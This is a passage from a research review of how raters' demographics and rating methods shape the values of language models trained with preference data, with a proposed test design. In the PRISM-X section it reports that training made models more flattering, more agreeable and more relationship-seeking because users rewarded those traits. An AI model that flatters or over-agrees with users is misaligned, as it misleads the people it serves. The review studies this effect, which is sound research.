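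The experiments also varied different stages of training. Christian and colleagues held the preference data fixed and changed the starting model, while Bhatia and colleagues changed the post-training data and looked for shifts in each model's values. Each design isolates the effect of the stage it varied, but can't measure how much the other contributes. Comparing the two would require a single experiment that varies both the starting model and the post-training data and scores the results with the same test. Bhatia and colleagues came closest, since they trained Llama and Qwen on the same examples and saw similar shifts, but both models had already been trained on large amounts of web text and may have started with similar values.

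The neutrality of base models may also help explain why example answers have such a strong effect, since training moves a probability most easily when it starts near one half. Preference optimization begins after those examples have pushed the model to one side, so it has to work against whatever they taught.

### What the experiments imply about raters

None of these experiments shows how much of the WEIRD pattern comes from raters. The researchers measured agency, stances on political topics and agreement with groups of Americans, but none compared the trained models with the populations of different countries. Swapping the labels on abortion showed that raters' judgements can determine a model's stance almost completely when the answers they compare take different sides. But most pairs of answers in the public datasets that many open developers use don't take different sides.

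In models trained on such data, raters therefore probably have little direct influence on stances on contested public questions, and the example answers and the starting model probably have more. Raters could have more influence on tone, which the classification of stances did not capture. A larger influence also can't be ruled out in commercial models, because the leading companies do not publish their preference data. A company that has its raters compare a refusal with a frank answer, or secular advice with religious advice, is giving them responses with a wide value gap.

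Even if ratings have little effect on a model's values, the people who gave them may have had more. OpenAI's 2022 contractors also wrote example answers, which may have influenced the model more than their ratings did. A company that recruited raters from fifty countries but kept a narrow group of writers, or took its examples from an existing American model, would diversify only the rating stage, when the model's stances are harder to change.

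## Training experiments that change who rates

The most direct way to measure how raters affect a model is to train it twice, by the same method, on different people's judgements. A few teams have done this with raters who differed in gender, politics, ethnicity or overall demographic mix, and one team compared ratings pooled across many countries with each user's own. None compared raters from WEIRD countries with raters from elsewhere, so their results are only indirect evidence about the WEIRD sampling problem.

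### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five answers to requests about gender and rated each one on five qualities, including toxicity, emotional awareness and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The answers came from an uncensored open model, which the researchers sometimes told to write as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, so participants saw a wider range of views than most public preference datasets contain.

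Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. Conservatives' odds of rating an answer as more emotionally aware were 27% higher than liberals', and Black participants' odds were 44% higher than White participants'. The paper describes these figures as if they were differences in the ratings themselves, which makes them sound larger than they are. On an evenly split question, they amount to gaps of about 5, 6 and 9 percentage points. Living in Germany instead of the United States made no detectable difference to ratings of any of the five qualities.

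The team then used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups, and GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 points less toxic, on a 100-point scale, than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware answers 4.9 percentage points more often than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings did so 4.6 points more often than those trained on Black participants'. These gaps are small, but they are direct evidence that a model's behavior depends on whose ratings it is trained on.

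The meaning of these gaps is less clear. Conservative and Black participants had found the original answers more emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on that quality. These participants may have accepted weaker answers, which training then reinforced. Or GPT-4o-mini's scores may be closer to White liberals' judgments of emotional awareness, which would lower the scores of models that other groups preferred. Two human experts agreed with its scores about 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers, but the researchers did not ask members of each group to judge the finished models. The comparison by ethnicity also rests on little data, since the 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness.

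Changing how the ratings were recorded and combined had a larger effect than changing who gave them. The table shows how much each version of the data lowered toxicity compared with the untrained models, again on a 100-point scale.

| Form of the ratings | Drop in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, every rating kept | 24.2 |
| Five-point scale, ratings averaged | 22.9 |
| Three-point scale, every rating kept | 22.5 |
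| Two-point scale, every rating kept | 19.8 |
| Five-point scale, majority's rating only | 15.8 |
| Five-point scale, one rater picked at random | 14.6 |
| Five-point scale, unanimous answers only | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote lowered toxicity by a further 8.4 points, more than twice the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. Part of this could come from having more training examples. Raters were unanimous on only about 15% of the answers, so the last model in the table had few examples to train on. But averaging the ratings worked nearly as well as keeping them all, even though it leaves one rating per answer, as a majority vote does. A majority vote seems to discard useful information about how strongly people object.

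This finding concerns toxicity and does not show that minority views survived training. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), a paper on Malaysia, points out that even a diverse rater pool can produce a reward model that reflects a single outlook.

The main limitation for the WEIRD question is the choice of countries. Germany and the United States are both WEIRD, and Ali and colleagues did not train a separate model for each. Prompts about gender may also divide men from women, and liberals from conservatives, more than most other prompts would.

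### A panel chosen by lottery

A company with a skewed rater pool can try to correct the mix. Sana and colleagues did this with sortition, a lottery with demographic quotas that citizens' assemblies use to select members. Their pool was the 1,394 PRISM participants who had supplied usable comparisons, and they set the quotas to match American adults. Each category's share of the panel could differ from its share of the American population by up to a tenth of the population share. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members.

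Many different panels of 145 would satisfy the quotas, so the lottery assigns each a probability. The method sets these probabilities to maximize the lowest selection chance of any person, then the next lowest, and so on. People with identical demographic traits get equal chances. A rater's selection probability, πi, is the total probability of all the panels that include that rater. The average is 145/1,394, or about 0.10, but a rater from a group that PRISM underrepresents has a higher chance.

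The researchers used the lottery in two ways. They drew one panel and trained a model only on its members' comparisons. They also trained a model on everybody's comparisons, weighted by selection probability. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which is large when the model favours answers that the raters rejected. If Li is the average loss on rater i's comparisons, the weighted version minimizes

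loss = sum over all raters of (πi × Li) / sum over all raters of πi

If a rater has a selection probability of 0.4 and made 40 comparisons, each comparison has a weight of 0.4/40, or 0.01. With a selection probability of 0.04, the weight would be 0.001. Dividing by the number of comparisons stops prolific raters from dominating.

The formula also equals the average loss over all the panels the lottery might draw. A panel's loss is the average of its 145 members' losses, and rater i is on the panel with probability πi. The average over panels is therefore the sum of πi × Li divided by 145, which is also the sum of the selection probabilities.

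Sana and colleagues judged the models using 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers five times per question. A model earned a point for every other model ranked below it, so its average score could range from 0 to 4. The table gives the results for the largest model, a Llama with 8 billion parameters.

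| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One panel chosen by lottery | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's representative American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| All raters, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| None (base model) | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the panel's model beat the unweighted model 61.8% of the time, while the weighted model beat it only 52.0% of the time. The models ranked in the same order at 1 and 3 billion parameters, though the advantage of weighting was about half as large (0.04 points instead of 0.08).

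Sana and colleagues conclude that a more representative pool brings a model closer to the public's values, but the size of the panel's lead is hard to explain that way. Weighting aims for the same balance of groups as the panels do on average, so if balance were the reason, the weighted model should have come much closer to the panel's model. The models also differed in how often their training data was repeated. Each trained for the same number of steps, so training went through the smaller datasets more often: about 20 times for the panel, 12 for the American sample and twice for the two full datasets. The models' scores follow the same order. The researchers shortened training for the first two models as a check, and the ranking held, but by the same calculation those models still went through their data about 12 and 7 times.

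They also drew only one panel and trained no model on 145 raters picked without quotas for comparison. A lucky draw, or some benefit of training repeatedly on a few people, could therefore explain part of the result. The test of weighted against unweighted training is cleaner because both models were trained on the same comparisons about equally often. Even there, the weights not only corrected the demographic mix but also gave prolific raters less influence.

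Only 56 of the panel's 145 members lived in the United States, yet the model trained on their data did better on American principles than the one trained on data from 230 Americans. Either residence mattered less than age, religion and the other quotas, or answers scored well for qualities that have little to do with American values, such as clarity and care. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and ranked the answers, so its biases could also have influenced the scores.

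The study adjusted a pool drawn from many countries to match one WEIRD country, and measured success by that country's standards. The formula would work equally well with quotas for the world's population, but reweighting could not add the views of Egyptians or Indonesians who don't speak English, because PRISM included none.

### Pooled ratings and each user's own

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues narrowed the rater pool to a single person by personalizing a model to each participant. They stored what the model had learned about each person as ten artificial tokens, placed before that person's messages. Participants tried the personalized model, a pooled model, the original model and one that received a written description of the user. The original model was a version of Llama that Meta had already post-trained, so the PRISM ratings added to whatever Meta's own raters had taught it.

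When participants saw one reply from each model, they picked the personalized model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, the original 22.0% and the model with the written description 17.7%. After longer conversations, they rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the original on a 100-point scale and the personalized model 5.8 points above it, so learning about the individual added only about 1.5 points.

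Much of the gain from training came from longer answers. The two trained models' first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original. Each additional 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being chosen by 1.57, so 49 more characters would raise the odds by roughly 25%. The odds actually rose by 31% for the pooled model and 46% for the personalized one. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the pooled model lost most of its advantage, while the personalized model kept a significant lead over the original.

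Training also changed the style of the answers. GPT-5.4 scored the two trained models about half a point higher on ten-point scales for flattery and excessive agreement, for seeking a relationship with the user, and for specific advice. People gave higher ratings to conversations with more of each trait, even after the researchers controlled for length. Specific advice had the strongest association, at 4.9 rating points for each point on the scale, compared with 2.3 for flattery.

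Recruiting people from many countries did not prevent training from favouring flattering answers, because the participants shared a taste for them. The experiment offers less information about values, because it measured how much people liked the models, and Kirk and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings of any single country or region.

### Models in place of missing raters

A company that can't recruit certain people might ask a model to rate answers as those people would. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested whether 23 open models, 11 base and 12 post-trained, can do this. The models rated tweets for intimacy, Reddit comments for offensiveness and workplace emails for politeness. The researchers compared each model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with the ratings chosen by people of a given gender, age, race or education,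 and scored the similarity from 0 to 1.

With no description of the rater, every model matched White people better than Black or Asian people, averaged over the three tasks. Every model also matched college graduates better than people with only a high-school education. AI feedback could therefore reproduce a skew like that of an educated, mostly White rater pool even if a developer hired no raters. The study did not test GPT-4o-mini or ratings of emotional awareness, but if GPT-4o-mini shares this tendency, it would be a concern for Ali and colleagues' experiment.

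Describing the rater improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 post-trained models, it helped five, made five worse and left two about the same. The effect also differed between groups. On offensive comments, telling a post-trained model to answer as a White person changed little, but telling it to answer as a Black person lowered its similarity to Black people's ratings by 0.074. The drop was 0.087 for a Black woman.

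The models' ratings exaggerated some differences between groups and showed others that people's ratings did not. Black participants rated the comments 0.052 more offensive than average on a scale from 0 to 1, but telling post-trained models to answer as a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet telling a model to answer as a woman raised its rating by 0.039. Asian participants found the emails slightly less polite than average, but telling the models to answer as an Asian person raised their politeness ratings.

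Kirk and colleagues found similar limits with GPT-4o. They gave it each participant's background and written preferences, then had it rank the four conversations that person had ranked. It identified the person's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. GPT-4o recovered the overall order of the four models, except that it swapped the top two. Simulated raters may therefore be useful for estimating what most people like but poor substitutes for particular people.

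Neither study tested whether a model can rate answers as people in an unrepresented country would. More recent models predicted national survey answers fairly well when Daryani and colleagues named the country, and they might also do better at this task. But survey averages may already be in the training text, whereas a rater has to judge new answers. Occhipinti and colleagues also did not train a model on the simulated ratings, so it is unknown how much the errors in those ratings would affect an assistant trained on them.

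### Training data from Islamic scholarship

Another option is to choose a moral tradition openly and have experts in it write the training data. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, did this for Islamic ethics, theology and law. Seven scholars spent about a year questioning three language models at a time on subjects from bioethics to women's rights. When at least one model's answer was unacceptable, the scholars supplied a better one, usually by writing or revising it themselves. They produced 2,782 example answers in Arabic and English and 5,386 preference pairs, each with an approved and a rejected answer.

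The seven scholars, who all had doctorates or doctoral training, served as authorities on a tradition. They were not trying to represent Muslim opinion, and they would be a very poor sample of the world's Muslims. Under their principles, for example, an answer had to distinguish views on which scholars agree from minority views, and it could challenge assumptions about rights or autonomy in the user's request.

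The team added the new examples to an existing training programme for a small version of Google's Gemma, where they made up less than 0.1% of the fine-tuning data. Three senior scholars then compared answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the model trained with the new examples in 51.3% of judgements and the model trained without them in 14.4%. The rest were ties or cases where both answers failed.

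The preference pairs added much less. A model trained on both the examples and the pairs won 28.0% of judgements and lost 20.9% against the model trained on the examples alone, a difference that could easily be chance. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that example answers do more than preference data to set a model's stances. However, the pairs mostly covered the same questions as the examples, and Sencar and colleagues did not train a model on the pairs alone.

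Other features of the test make the size of the gain uncertain. The new model's answers averaged 340 words, more than twice the old model's average, and longer answers won more often. Each scholar preferred the new model overall, but they seldom agreed on individual questions. Since the scholars had helped write the principles, their judgements show that the model moved towards what they wanted, but not whether users in Cairo or Jakarta would prefer its advice.

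Results may also depend on the starting model. *LKValues* (2026) used training data built around Sri Lankan values and found large improvements in Qwen models, but the same method did not work consistently on Aya-Expanse, another multilingual model family.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have trained the same model on ratings from WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries with everything else fixed. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) comes closest. It adapted reward models to PRISM participants in seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and South Africa as well as Australia and Canada. But PRISM participants wrote their own requests, so the Chilean and Canadian reward models were trained on different conversations as well as ratings from different people.

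Two other studies also changed more than the raters. *CARE* (2025) compared a Llama model trained on general preference data with one trained on cultural preferences in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, so the questions and answers differed as well as the raters. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) trained separate versions of models for China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, using existing datasets that had been produced in different ways.

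A proper test would use a single set of requests and candidate answers, translated for every country. The answers to each request should take different positions on family, religion or authority. Representative samples of people from several WEIRD and several non-WEIRD countries would compare the answers under the same instructions. The test would need several countries of each kind because any difference between Egypt and the United States might be specific to Egypt.

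Each sample should include people with and without degrees. Researchers could then train on graduates' ratings alone and see whether national differences shrink, as they may have among OpenAI's contractors in 2022. They could also repeat the ratings with a company's guidelines to measure how much the guidelines reduce those differences.

The researchers would train the same starting model on equal amounts of data from each rater pool, with several runs per pool. They would also train models on random halves of one pool to measure how much two models differ by chance. Repeating everything with a second starting model, pretrained on a different mix of languages, would let them compare the effect of raters with the effect of pretraining. People from all the countries would judge the finished assistants' advice on new requests, rather than leaving this to another model.

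In the job-offer example, with a penalty weight of 0.1, the simple formula predicts that models trained separately on the two groups' ratings would give opposite advice almost every time. If real models came out nearly alike, comparing the ratings would help show whether the groups had agreed in the first place or training had failed to pass on their disagreement.

Community Alignment, the dataset from Zhang and colleagues, already contains part of the data needed for a first experiment. Its raters come from Brazil and India as well as three WEIRD countries.
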